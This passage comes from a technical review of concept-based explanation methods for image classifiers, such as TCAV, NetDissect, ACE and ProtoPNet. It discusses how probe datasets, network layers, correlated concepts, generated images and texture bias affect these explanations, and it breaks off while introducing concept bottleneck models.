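*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explained the same classifier with two probe datasets, both parts of Broden. The classifier was a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. ADE20k has 19,733 images and Pascal has 10,103.

The simplest of the three methods they tried predicts the classifier's output from a weighted sum of the concepts that annotators marked in each image. These were the concepts with the largest weights for four scenes:

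| Predicted scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Ice hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, street light | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

The dog in the cornfield probably comes from Pascal, where 12 per cent of images show dogs, compared with 0.5 per cent in ADE20k.

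The second method, NetDissect, names neurons, the individual numbers in an activation. It finds the image regions where a neuron is most active and compares them with the regions that annotators marked for each concept. A concept's score is the area the two sets of regions share divided by the total area they cover. The neuron gets the name of the highest-scoring concept if that score exceeds 0.04. Of the 123 neurons that got a name with both datasets, the main paper gives the number with two very different names as 60, while the full list in its appendix has 69. Neuron 239, for example, was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

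A neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so both names might be right, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that only 7 of the 69 neurons scored above 0.04 for both concepts. However, the two datasets use different names for some objects. ADE20k calls a bus an "autobus" and an aeroplane a "plane". Nine of the 69 neurons were named "bus" with Pascal, and all nine scored zero for "bus" in ADE20k, probably because that label doesn't exist there. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the labels rather than the images.

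For TCAV, the researchers trained two CAVs for each of 32 fairly common concepts, one on ADE20k and one on Pascal. The CAVs recognised their concepts well, ranking a random image with the concept above a random image without it 92 per cent of the time in ADE20k and 88 per cent in Pascal. But the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, which puts them roughly 85 degrees apart. Two random directions in the layer used, which has 512 dimensions, typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. The similarity between the two CAVs was 0.03 for "chair" and 0.27 for "ceiling".

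The fitting method may explain part of the difference Ramaswamy and colleagues found between CAVs from different probe datasets. They used logistic regression, which can tilt a CAV away from its concept to cancel out noise. They compared the CAVs rather than the TCAV scores, so it is unclear how many conclusions about classes would have changed.

Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. To measure how well each dataset matched the classifier's training data, the researchers reset the network's final layer and retrained it on the probe images to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained network did so for 75.7 per cent of images in ADE20k and 63.7 per cent in Pascal. The figure was 89.3 per cent for a bird classifier tested with photographs much like its training data. They treat these figures as upper limits on how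 much of a classifier's behaviour an explanation learned from the same images can capture.

They recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the training data, but admit that this is hard because few datasets have concept labels. For the same reason, they tested each method on only one classifier.

### Sampling error within one dataset

Two probe datasets would give somewhat different results even if both were random samples from the same source. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on this error for methods that name neurons. One measure of how well a neuron matches a concept is the AUC, the probability that the neuron is more active for an image with the concept than for one without it. If a share $\rho$ of the $N$ probe images shows the concept, then with probability at least $1-\delta$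 the measured AUC is within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)N}}$$

of its true value. For "dog", with a probability of 95 per cent, this gives a margin of 0.04 in Pascal and 0.14 in ADE20k. ADE20k has nearly twice as many images, but dogs are so rare in it that the result is less certain.

A user can also estimate the error by resampling. Yan and colleagues resample the dataset 100 times with replacement and name the neuron each time. They report the most frequent names that together cover at least 95 of the 100 runs. In a ResNet-50, NetDissect's names were more stable than those from CLIP-Dissect, a method that matches neurons to words using CLIP. Like TCAV's repeated runs, resampling can't reveal bias, because every resample of Pascal will still have people and animals on the beds.

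### Images with known answers

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues created a dataset called Elements to study CAVs in a network whose use of concepts was known. Each computer-generated image contains four simple objects. In the standard version, each object has one of six colours, one of five shapes and one of three textures, and varies in size, brightness and position. The classes are combinations of these properties, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", and one image can belong to many classes.

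Each combination has its own class, so a network can be accurate only if it distinguishes all the colours, shapes and textures. A small convolutional network classified new images with 99.98 per cent accuracy. The researchers could then change either the training images or the concept images and see how this affected the CAVs.

### Different layers can disagree

The same concept images produce a separate CAV at every layer. Suppose $f$ is the part of the network between two layers, with CAVs $v_1$ and $v_2$. The CAVs have the same effect on the network only if

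$$f(a+v_1) = f(a)+v_2$$

for every activation $a$ at the first layer. Nicolson and colleagues proved that this requires $f$ to be a linear function, possibly plus one that repeats itself exactly each time the activation moves by $v_1$. Ordinary layers don't have this form. Suppose $v_1$ adds 1 to a number, and the next step replaces negative numbers with zero. If the number was 2, the output rises by 1. If it was −0.5, the output rises by 0.5, and if it was −3, the output doesn't change. No single $v_2$ can match all three.

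TCAV scores from different layers can contradict each other. For the class "solid red squares" in the Elements dataset, the concept "cross" seemed to raise the class's logit at one layer and lower it at the next, although the linear classifiers recognised crosses with over 93 per cent accuracy at both. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes had a positive effect on "tiger" at a late layer and no clear effect earlier.

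To see how common this is, the researchers calculated the share $q$ of layers at which a concept's score was above the average for random CAVs. Their consistency score is $|2q-1|$, so if six out of eight layers are above the average, the score is 0.5. The mean was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ImageNet, so layers usually agreed. But for 23 per cent of concept-class combinations in Elements and 14 per cent in ImageNet, the score was 0.5 or less, so at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

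Different layers may represent different aspects of a concept. When the researchers generated images to match the "car" CAVs, early layers produced box-like shapes and later ones recognisable sections of cars. They recommend computing CAVs at several layers, but a user who gets conflicting scores still has to decide which aspect of "car" was meant.

### Entangled concepts

A CAV is entangled with a second concept if it also separates images that show the second concept from images that don't. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the Elements dataset. In the first, every combination of properties was equally common. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and no other shape was.

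The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were not positively similar in the version where all combinations were equally common, and were slightly similar when only triangles could be red. When red and triangle always occurred together, their CAVs were nearly as similar to each other as two CAVs for the same concept. The "red" CAV also tended to point away from blue and green, since an object can have only one colour.

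In the version where only triangles could be red, the researchers computed TCAV scores for "striped triangles". The class is defined by texture and shape, yet "red" also scored high. They call this score misleading because the network recognised all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it can't have needed the colour. But the network may still have learned to use the colour without depending on it, since every striped red object in this dataset is a triangle and red is therefore real evidence for the class.

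Entanglement can also come from the concept images alone. In ImageNet experiments by Nicolson and colleagues, the CAV for "hedge" resembled the one for "sidewalk" because many of the hedge photographs also showed a path or road. They recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts and checking that the similarities make sense.

### Where the concept appears

In a convolutional network, a CAV contains a separate vector for each position in the activation grid. If the concept images show stripes only on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". To detect this, Nicolson and colleagues plot the length of the vector at each position, which they call the spatial norm. If the vector is (3, 4) at a position on the left and (0.3, 0.4) at one on the right, the norms are 5 and 0.5, and the left position will usually affect the concept sensitivity far more.

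The researchers made concept images with stripes on one side only, and the CAVs' spatial norms were high on that side. When the stripes could be anywhere, individual CAVs were still uneven, but averaging 30 of them removed the unevenness.

Because a CAV can depend on where the concept appears in the images, a user can test whether a network is sensitive to a concept's position. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for stripes on the left scored high, while the one for stripes on the right often scored no differently from random CAVs. But a user whose concept images always show the subject in the centre will test for position unintentionally. In ImageNet, some concepts scored above neutral when the edges of their images were greyed out and below neutral when the middle was, or the reverse.

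### Plausible scores from poor CAVs

Nicolson and colleagues tried all three checks on a ResNet-50 they had trained to detect melanoma, using 70 images for each medical sign. The linear classifiers recognised the signs with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy when the comparison images were random skin images, and with 60 to 75 per cent accuracy when they were images that doctors had labelled as lacking the sign. But with the labelled images, the CAVs for regular and irregular blood vessels, which should be opposites, became more similar to each other than to the CAV for any other sign, probably because they shared comparison images.

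The researchers concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores. But someone who looked only at the scores would probably have trusted them, because irregular signs scored high for melanoma, as a doctor would expect, and the scores were mostly consistent across layers.

The checks also revealed a problem with "dark borders", a possible irrelevant cue in the photographs. Its CAV was concentrated at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the concept images made the linear classifier more accurate but barely changed the spatial norms. For a ruler, another such cue, the effect on melanoma predictions appeared positive at one layer and negative at another.

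### Concepts that occur together

If all the concept images for "stripes" also show grass, the label could refer to either. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) measured how much overlap it takes to cause problems. They studied a network trained to predict labelled concepts, which is the first part of a concept bottleneck model, rather than TCAV. The images were computer-generated scenes with two to four objects, and the concepts were six shapes. They varied how often two of the shapes occurred together in training, then tested the network on scenes in which all the shapes occurred independently.

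The network kept recognising a torus (a ring) however strongly its presence was correlated with that of an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). Its accuracy for the icosphere began to fall at a correlation of about 0.9, or lower with less training data. When the two shapes always occurred together, accuracy was 99.5 per cent for the torus and 43.1 per cent for the icosphere, because the network had learned the easier shape and used it as a stand-in for the other. With cubes and spheres, it learned neither properly, and accuracy was 66.1 per cent for cubes and 78.4 per cent for spheres.

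An ordinary test set hides this failure because it contains the same correlation. Heidemann and colleagues suggest comparing accuracy on images that show exactly one of the two concepts with accuracy on images that show both or neither. Such images can be scarce. In a dataset of German traffic signs, only 18 of 903 concept pairs had enough of them.

The researchers tried two remedies. One was to train a separate network for each concept, which protected the concepts outside the correlated pair. For example, when cylinders and tori always occurred together, accuracy for cubes had dropped to 74.6 per cent, although cubes were independent of both. Separate networks raised cube accuracy by about 16 percentage points but did not improve accuracy for cylinders, which stayed below 50 per cent.

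The other remedy was to give more weight during training to images that show only one of the two concepts. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy for the icosphere from 71.9 to 80.6 per cent, and for cubes paired with cones from 75.6 to 83.2 per cent. It can't help when the correlation is perfect, because no image shows one concept without the other. That could easily happen to a TCAV user with only a few dozen concept images.

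### The images available to ACE and ProtoPNet

ACE forms its concepts only from segments of images of the class it explains. Ghorbani and colleagues note that almost every picture of a police van includes asphalt, so asphalt forms a cluster, even though it is presumably just as common in pictures of ambulances and taxis.

The TCAV step can partly correct this, and it did give asphalt a low score for police vans. But that score depends only on the logit of one class. Tyres might raise the logits for "police van" and "ambulance" equally, and would then score high for both classes without helping the network tell them apart. Similarly, the jerseys that ACE found for "basketball" might also raise the logit for "volleyball".

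The sample of 50 images can also determine whether a concept appears at all. Suppose a concept occurs in 30 per cent of a class's photographs and yields five segments each time, all in the same cluster. It passes ACE's filter if it occurs in at least 13 of the 50 images. This happens in about 78 per cent of random samples, so roughly one user in five would miss the concept. If it occurs in 20 per cent of photographs, four users in five would miss it. The main experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues don't repeat the extraction on other images of the same class, so they don't show how much the concepts or their ranking would change.

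ProtoPNet, developed by Chen and colleagues, uses more information about other classes because its separation cost discourages prototypes that match common background. But projection still picks patches only from the class's own training images. If every training photograph of a gull shows it on water, and no other species appears on water, a patch of water can become a gull prototype despite the separation cost.

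The water prototype in ProtoPNet would correctly show that the network relies on water, whereas a skewed sample in ACE changes the explanation while the classifier stays the same. Direct evidence of the sample's effect is lacking here for ProtoPNet as well, because the comparison between cropped and full bird photographs measured accuracy, not which patches became prototypes.

### Generated concept images

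An image generator could supply as many concept images as a user wants. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) compared generated images with real photographs for 41 concepts, which they classed as 25 textures and 16 objects. For each concept, they used 50 to 120 photographs and made 200 images with each of three generators (Flux 1.1, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5). They computed CAVs at two layers in each of four networks.

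The average cosine similarity between real and generated CAVs was 0.54 for the first two generators and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion. Even these modest figures may overstate the similarity. Each CAV was the mean for its concept images minus the mean for a shared set of comparison images, and subtracting the same mean from both tends to make them more alike.

The researchers don't report separate averages for textures and objects, but their results for individual concepts include successes and failures in both groups. The table gives the range across the three generators for four concepts, with importance measured by Visual-TCAV.

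| Concept and class | Type | Similarity of CAVs | Importance, real images | Importance, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honeycombed" for honeycomb | Texture | 0.71–0.87 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.19 |
| "Spotted" for dalmatian | Texture | 0.35–0.55 | 0.17 | 0.02–0.03 |
| "Steeple" for church | Object | 0.73–0.84 | 0.11 | 0.07–0.11 |
| "Cast iron" for waffle iron | Object | 0.16–0.31 | 0.13 | 0.03–0.04 |

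Astolfi and colleagues cite earlier work in which generated images did worse for complex concepts such as three-dimensional objects. Their own results don't show an obvious gap like this, though the grouping of concepts is debatable, since cast iron is a material.

Generated images were also too uniform. At every sample size, CAVs from two samples of generated images were more alike than CAVs from two samples of real photographs. A user who checked only whether the CAV was stable would therefore prefer the generated images, even though they cover less of the concept's natural variety.

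The researchers then used GPT-Image-1 to edit the concepts out of the class images. The concepts' importance fell by an average of 0.031 when the CAVs came from real photographs, but by only 0.013 to 0.016 when they came from generated images.

TCAV scores sometimes changed enough to reverse a conclusion when the concept images came from a different source. The average score of "woven" for the class "overskirt" was 0.05 with real photographs and with Stable Diffusion images, but above 0.6 with images from the other two generators. Scores also depended on which real photographs were used. For "dalmatian", real pictures of "dotted" textures gave an average score of 0.17, while real pictures of "spotted" things gave 0.94.

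## Why are textures and colours captured more easily than objects and attributes?

Better images would address only one of Sinha and Zhang's two criticisms. The other is that input-space concepts are "non-semantic", which could mean either that the methods favour low-level patterns, such as colours and textures, over objects, parts and attributes, or that the concepts the methods capture have no meaning for people.

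Concept-based methods could capture textures and colours more easily because of the classifier, the layer analysed, how the method divides images, how it measures similarity, or features that a set of images happens to share.

### Does the classifier itself rely on texture?

If a network recognises zebras by their stripes, an explanation that returns stripes is correct. Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether Inception-V3 could recognise a class from the concepts that ACE had cut out of images, even when they were out of place. For each of 100 classes, they made 100 images by scattering examples of the four most important concepts over a blank background. The network classified more than 80 per cent of these images correctly in 20 classes, and more than 40 per cent in over half of the classes. Guessing among 1,000 classes would succeed 0.1 per cent of the time (the paper prints 0.001 per cent,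 apparently by mistake). The network could recognise "zebra" from pieces of zebra skin and "basketball" from jerseys.

For those classes, the network doesn't need the parts to be in the right places. But a stitched piece can contain a whole eye or wheel, so the test doesn't separate texture from the shape of small parts.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with pictures in which they conflict (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four networks then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

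$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

When an image's shape and texture pointed to different objects, the share of decisions that followed shape rather than texture was 95.9 per cent for people, 42.9 for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. Most of these networks would usually classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

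One reason may be that small patches contain enough information to classify most ImageNet photographs. Brendel and Bethge built BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 that can't combine information across more than a small square of the image. Geirhos and colleagues compared BagNets with an ordinary ResNet-50, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five guesses. They also trained and tested all the networks on Stylized-ImageNet, in which style transfer gives each photograph the texture of a random painting.

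| Network | ImageNet (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 by 9 pixels | 70.0 | 10.0 |
| BagNet, 17 by 17 pixels | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet, 33 by 33 pixels | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |

Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised the shape bias of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 22 to 81 per cent. Convolutional networks can therefore learn shapes, but they may not do so when textures are enough to classify the training images correctly.

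### Texture bias since 2025

Newer studies disagree about how strong the texture bias was. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that style transfer applies the conflicting texture to the background as well as the object, which gives texture an unfair advantage. The transferred texture also includes colours and bits of outline. The human participants chose their answers by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

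Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. Cutting an image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles disrupts its overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also disrupts the shapes of parts. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly keeps edges. The table shows what percentage of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture filter |
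|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

The researchers conclude that networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a part, and not on texture. But by their own measures, the filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Because the treatments weren't equally strong, comparing networks and people under the same treatment is safer than comparing treatments. With the filter, the ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy, while people lost almost none. CLIP came close to people under every treatment.

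*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the complaint about backgrounds. Removing the conflicting texture from the background raised the measured shape bias of ordinary, unchanged networks about as much as training on stylised images did.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also points out a problem with shape bias. Because it is a ratio, a network that recognises 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. The paper also reports that people often disagree about which texture a conflict picture contains. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape.

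Their own test uses cleaner pictures that isolate either shape or texture. A network scores 1 for a picture if it ranks the correct class first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. The texture preference is the average score for texture divided by the sum of the averages for texture and shape. For ResNet-50 it was 0.49, almost neutral, compared with 0.77 on the older conflict pictures. They also tested six versions of OpenCLIP and DINOv2, large networks pretrained without ImageNet's class labels, and all six scored higher on shape than on texture. However, the test measures what a network can recognise from each cue alone, and a network that recognises both may still classify by texture when they conflict.

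Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, maintain that networks still rely heavily on texture, with a typical shape bias of 20 to 40 per cent. They trained a ResNet-50 on images that were at first blurred, faint and short of colour and then gradually sharpened, roughly as human vision develops from birth to the age of 25. Its shape bias was 90 per cent, compared with 34 per cent after ordinary training. These figures come from the disputed conflict pictures, but the network also did better on a separate test with abstract shapes hidden in scenes, where it identified the shape in 36 per cent of images, compared with 9 per cent for the ordinary network. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also found that ordinary networks mostly relied on texture when it conflicted with shape, and that language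 guidance during training moved them towards shape.

There is less evidence for models that combine vision and language, and *BareBones* (2026) notes that the debate over texture and shape hasn't had a comprehensive analysis for them. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) report in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* that earlier work found these models more shape-biased than the vision networks inside them. In their own test, they blended the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another. People named the coarse picture 80 per cent of the time, while four models from 2025 and 2026 did so 42 to 60 per cent of the time. Fine detail includes edges as well as texture, so this is only a hint that the models still use texture more than people do.

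How much a network relies on texture or colour also depends on the type of image it was trained on. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than those trained on ordinary photographs, and networks trained on medical images depended more on colour. A method that returns mostly colours for skin photographs may therefore be describing the network accurately.

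A reliance on texture could therefore explain much of what ACE finds in older convolutional networks, and less of what it would find in CLIP. One could test whether ACE itself is biased towards textures by running it on two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ordinary images and the other on stylised ones. If it returned just as many textures for the second network, which relies on shape, the method would be contributing to the bias. Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on only one network.

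### What a linear classifier can separate

TCAV can represent a concept only if a linear classifier can detect it from the layer's activations. Colours are much easier to detect this way than objects. The amount of red in an image is a weighted sum of its pixel values, so a linear classifier could detect it from the raw pixels. No fixed weighted sum of pixels detects a dog, because the dog may be anywhere in the image, at any size and in any pose.

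An image with two pixels, $a$ and $b$, each either 0 (black) or 1 (white), shows what the layers contribute. A linear classifier can tell an all-white image from an all-black one by checking whether $a + b > 1$. But it can't tell images with an edge, (1, 0) and (0, 1), from those without one, (0, 0) and (1, 1), because no straight line separates the two pairs. If a layer computes $a - b$ and $b - a$ and replaces negative results with zero, the two new numbers add up to 1 when there is an edge and 0 when there isn't. A linear classifier at the next layer can then find edges, but finding objects takes many such steps.

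Kim and colleagues trained CAV classifiers at each layer and found that accuracy was high for colours throughout the network and rose in later layers for objects. They treat this accuracy as a lower bound on what a layer has learned, because a layer can contain information about a concept that a flat boundary doesn't capture. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite Network Dissection, the 2017 study that introduced NetDissect, for the view that networks learn edges and textures in early layers and parts and objects in later ones.

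A user can reduce this disadvantage by choosing a late layer. ACE's layer reduces it only partly because it is a compromise between textures and objects.

Not every concept is easy to find, even in late layers. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet to predict the labelled concepts in Broden and in the bird dataset CUB. They measured success by average precision. To calculate it, they ranked the images by the classifier's confidence. For each image that shows the concept, they calculated what share of the images up to and including that one show it, then averaged these shares. If the only two images with a toilet come first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. They also adjusted the scores so that rare and common concepts were comparable.

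The median recognition score was 7.6 per cent for Broden's concepts, compared with 37.5 per cent for the scenes that researchers use them to explain. It was 2.3 per cent for bird concepts and 65.9 per cent for bird species. One existing method explained "bathroom" with toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to recognise than a bathroom. For "pasture", the cow was much easier to recognise than the scene (63.7 against 19.2 per cent), but each of the ten scenes checked had at least one concept among its top five that was harder to recognise than the scene itself.

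If a network recognises bathrooms better than toilets, it is unlikely to be recognising bathrooms mainly by their toilets. But the comparison favours the classes, because every layer of the network was trained to recognise scenes, while each concept got only a linear classifier on top of fixed activations. The medians also mix textures, parts and objects, so they don't show that textures are easier. The median for CUB's concepts was very low even though many of them are colours of particular body parts, such as brown wings, possibly because a colour can be easy to find in an image but hard to assign to the right part.

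### What a segment leaves out

ACE divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, so 55 per cent of the pieces come from the finest division and only 10 per cent from the coarsest. Even the coarsest pieces cover one fifteenth of the image on average, so an animal that fills half of the photograph would be spread over seven or eight of them. Because the segmentation algorithm groups pixels by colour, many pieces are likely to be fairly uniform patches.

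Ghorbani and colleagues write in the main text that they ignore a piece's proportions when they enlarge it, although their appendix mentions padding with grey. Without padding, a piece 28 pixels wide and 56 tall would be stretched to 8 times its width and 4 times its height when resized to 224 by 224 pixels. A round wheel in it would become an oval twice as wide as it is tall, but stripes would still look like stripes, and red would stay red. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of similarity works best for networks that tolerate such changes.

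The shuffling experiment suggests that small pieces lose something the network uses. The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83 per cent of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled 9 tiles, but only 28 per cent when they shuffled 36. Most of ACE's pieces are smaller than each of those 36 tiles. This evidence is indirect, because shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet, which may have reduced the network's accuracy.

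A single image segment can't capture some concepts. A window being above a wheel is a relation between two parts, and "long-legged" depends on the proportions of the whole animal. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE covers only concepts that exist as groups of pixels, and that more abstract ones may be hard to extract.

Cutting and resizing may therefore favour textures, but it is hard to say by how much, because SPACE and HU-MCD, which both beat ACE, changed how it groups the pieces as well as how it makes them. Cutting and resizing also can't explain a preference for textures in TCAV, whose users can supply whole photographs.

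### What the network treats as similar

ACE and ProtoPNet both compare patches by the distance between their activations. If the network ignores a difference that people notice, or notices one that people ignore, its groups and matches will look odd. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues put this doubt into the title of a 2021 workshop paper, *This Looks Like That... Does It?*

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, measured what ProtoPNet's similarity scores respond to. They trained the network on birds and then altered the hue, shape, texture, contrast or saturation of each image. To make the five changes comparable, they adjusted their strength until each moved the activations by the same average distance. The importance of a characteristic for one image is the drop in the similarity score, $g - \hat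 g$, where $g$ is the score before the change and $\hat g$ the score after it. For a prototype as a whole, they average these drops over the training images and give more weight to images that match it well:

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_k g_k\,(g_k-\hat g_k)}{\sum_k g_k}.$$

Suppose that changing the hue lowers the score from 4 to 3.5 in one image and from 1 to 0.9 in another. The importance of hue is the average drop weighted by the original scores, (4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1)/5 = 0.42. A simple average would give 0.3 because it weights both images equally, even though the second may hardly contain the prototype.

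Several ProtoPNet prototypes were misleading. One showed red webbed feet, and people would probably assume that the webbing mattered, but its similarity score depended mainly on hue. Another showed a red eye but responded to the dark and light stripes around it, so a bird with black eyes could also match. Across all 2,000 prototypes, contrast and saturation had only moderate effects, while hue, texture and shape each mattered a lot for some prototypes, so ProtoPNet's similarity can depend on shape as well as colour and texture.

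Nauta and colleagues had no human participants and judged for themselves what people would expect. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk instead, comparing ACE with six prototype networks on images of birds, cars, and ImageNet photographs of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves.

In one task, workers saw two highlighted patches from different methods and marked one, both or neither as good. A good patch had to show relevant, identifying parts of the subject and nothing else. In another task, they saw two pairs of patches and marked the pairs whose patches showed similar things. A pair was either a prototype and the region it matched in a new image, for the prototype networks, or two examples of the same concept, for ACE.

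| Method | Patches judged good (%) | Pairs judged similar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 |
| ACE | 53.3 | 30.6 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 |

For every method, workers judged fewer than half of the pairs similar, although the networks had treated these patches as close matches. The problem was clearest in TesNet, where nearly all prototypes looked sensible on their own but most didn't resemble the regions they matched.

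The exact percentages depend on the study design, since a worker may reject a reasonable pair when a better one is next to it. The mismatch is harder to dismiss because it appeared in all seven methods. But Davoodi and colleagues didn't record whether the mismatched patches shared a colour or texture, so their result shows that network similarity differs from human similarity but doesn't show that network similarity favours low-level patterns.

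### Features that images share by accident

If a layer produces 25,088 numbers and the user has 60 images, a linear classifier can almost always divide the images in any way, even at random. Testing the classifier on new images can show that a division was purely random, but it can't show that the classifier relied on an unintended feature if the new images share that feature, like the pinstripes in the "CEO" photographs.

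Colours and textures are captured more easily because a linear classifier can find them at every layer. If the photographs of a concept are slightly greener than the comparison images, the classifier can use that difference even at layers where it can't detect the concept itself. Gavrikov and colleagues cite research showing a similar effect inside networks, where features that are easy to read out can suppress more predictive features that are harder to read out.

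However, not all the accidental features found in CAVs are low-level. The "car" CAV responded to roads, and the "hedge" CAV resembled the "sidewalk" CAV, which are pairings of objects and surroundings that tend to appear together. The evidence shows that accidental features get into CAVs, but not that most of them are colours or textures.

### Do the concepts mean anything to people?

The best evidence that people find ACE's concepts coherent comes from two studies by Ghorbani and colleagues, each with 30 participants. In the first, participants saw six images and picked the one that didn't belong. They were right 99 per cent of the time with ACE's concepts and 97 per cent with hand-labelled concepts. The examples of a concept therefore look alike, but someone could succeed by matching colours without knowing what the images showed.

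The second study tested more directly whether people find the concepts meaningful. Participants saw four segments from one ACE concept and four random segments from the same class, with the photographs they came from. They picked the ACE concept as more meaningful 95.6 per cent of the time. They then described it in one word. On average, 56 per cent used the most common word or a synonym (a figure caption in the paper says 55), and 77 per cent of the answers were one of the two most common words. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". People wouldn't agree nearly this often if ACE captured only meaningless patterns.

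These results look much better than the 53 per cent of ACE patches that Davoodi and colleagues' workers accepted, but those workers were answering a different question. They should have rejected a patch of asphalt, for example, because it doesn't identify a police van, even though its meaning is clear. They also judged single patches, and a common theme is easier to see in four examples than in one. Davoodi and colleagues used a different network and different classes as well. Their figure for similar pairs is harder to reconcile with the 99 per cent in the first study, and suggests that ACE's groups are less coherent on some data than on others.

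These methods can also capture objects and parts. NetDissect labelled one neuron in the scene classifier that Ramaswamy and colleagues examined "autobus" with one probe dataset and "bus" with the other. ACE's published examples include car windows and human faces as well as blue patches and asphalt. On FunnyBirds, TCAV detected a network's reliance on a single body part when Pahde and colleagues computed the CAVs as differences of means.

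The general claim that input-space concepts are meaningless is therefore wrong. It is more credible that the methods favour low-level patterns, but none of these studies measured this directly. Ghorbani and colleagues give examples of textures and objects but do not count how many of each ACE returned.

Of the possible causes, the evidence is clearest for differences between layers, because linear classifiers can detect colours in layers where they still struggle to detect objects. There is equally good evidence that images with similar representations in a network don't always look similar to people, but this mismatch may not favour textures. Many older networks can classify photographs from small patches, although researchers still dispute how strongly these networks prefer texture to shape. Cutting up images and accidental low-level features could plausibly contribute too, but testing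 this would require changing one at a time while keeping the classifier the same.

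## Do concepts learned from labels or words avoid these limits?

Labels and words can define a concept without any example patches. The concept then has a name from the start, so nobody has to guess what a group of patches has in common. It can also be something no single patch shows, such as "long-legged". But the network may compute something other than what the name means.

### Concept bottleneck models

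A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, $g$, turns an image into one value per concept, and the second, $f$, predicts the class from those values alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained such models on bird photographs with 112 labelled attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and on knee X-rays with ten labelled signs of arthritis.

In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

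$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big].$$

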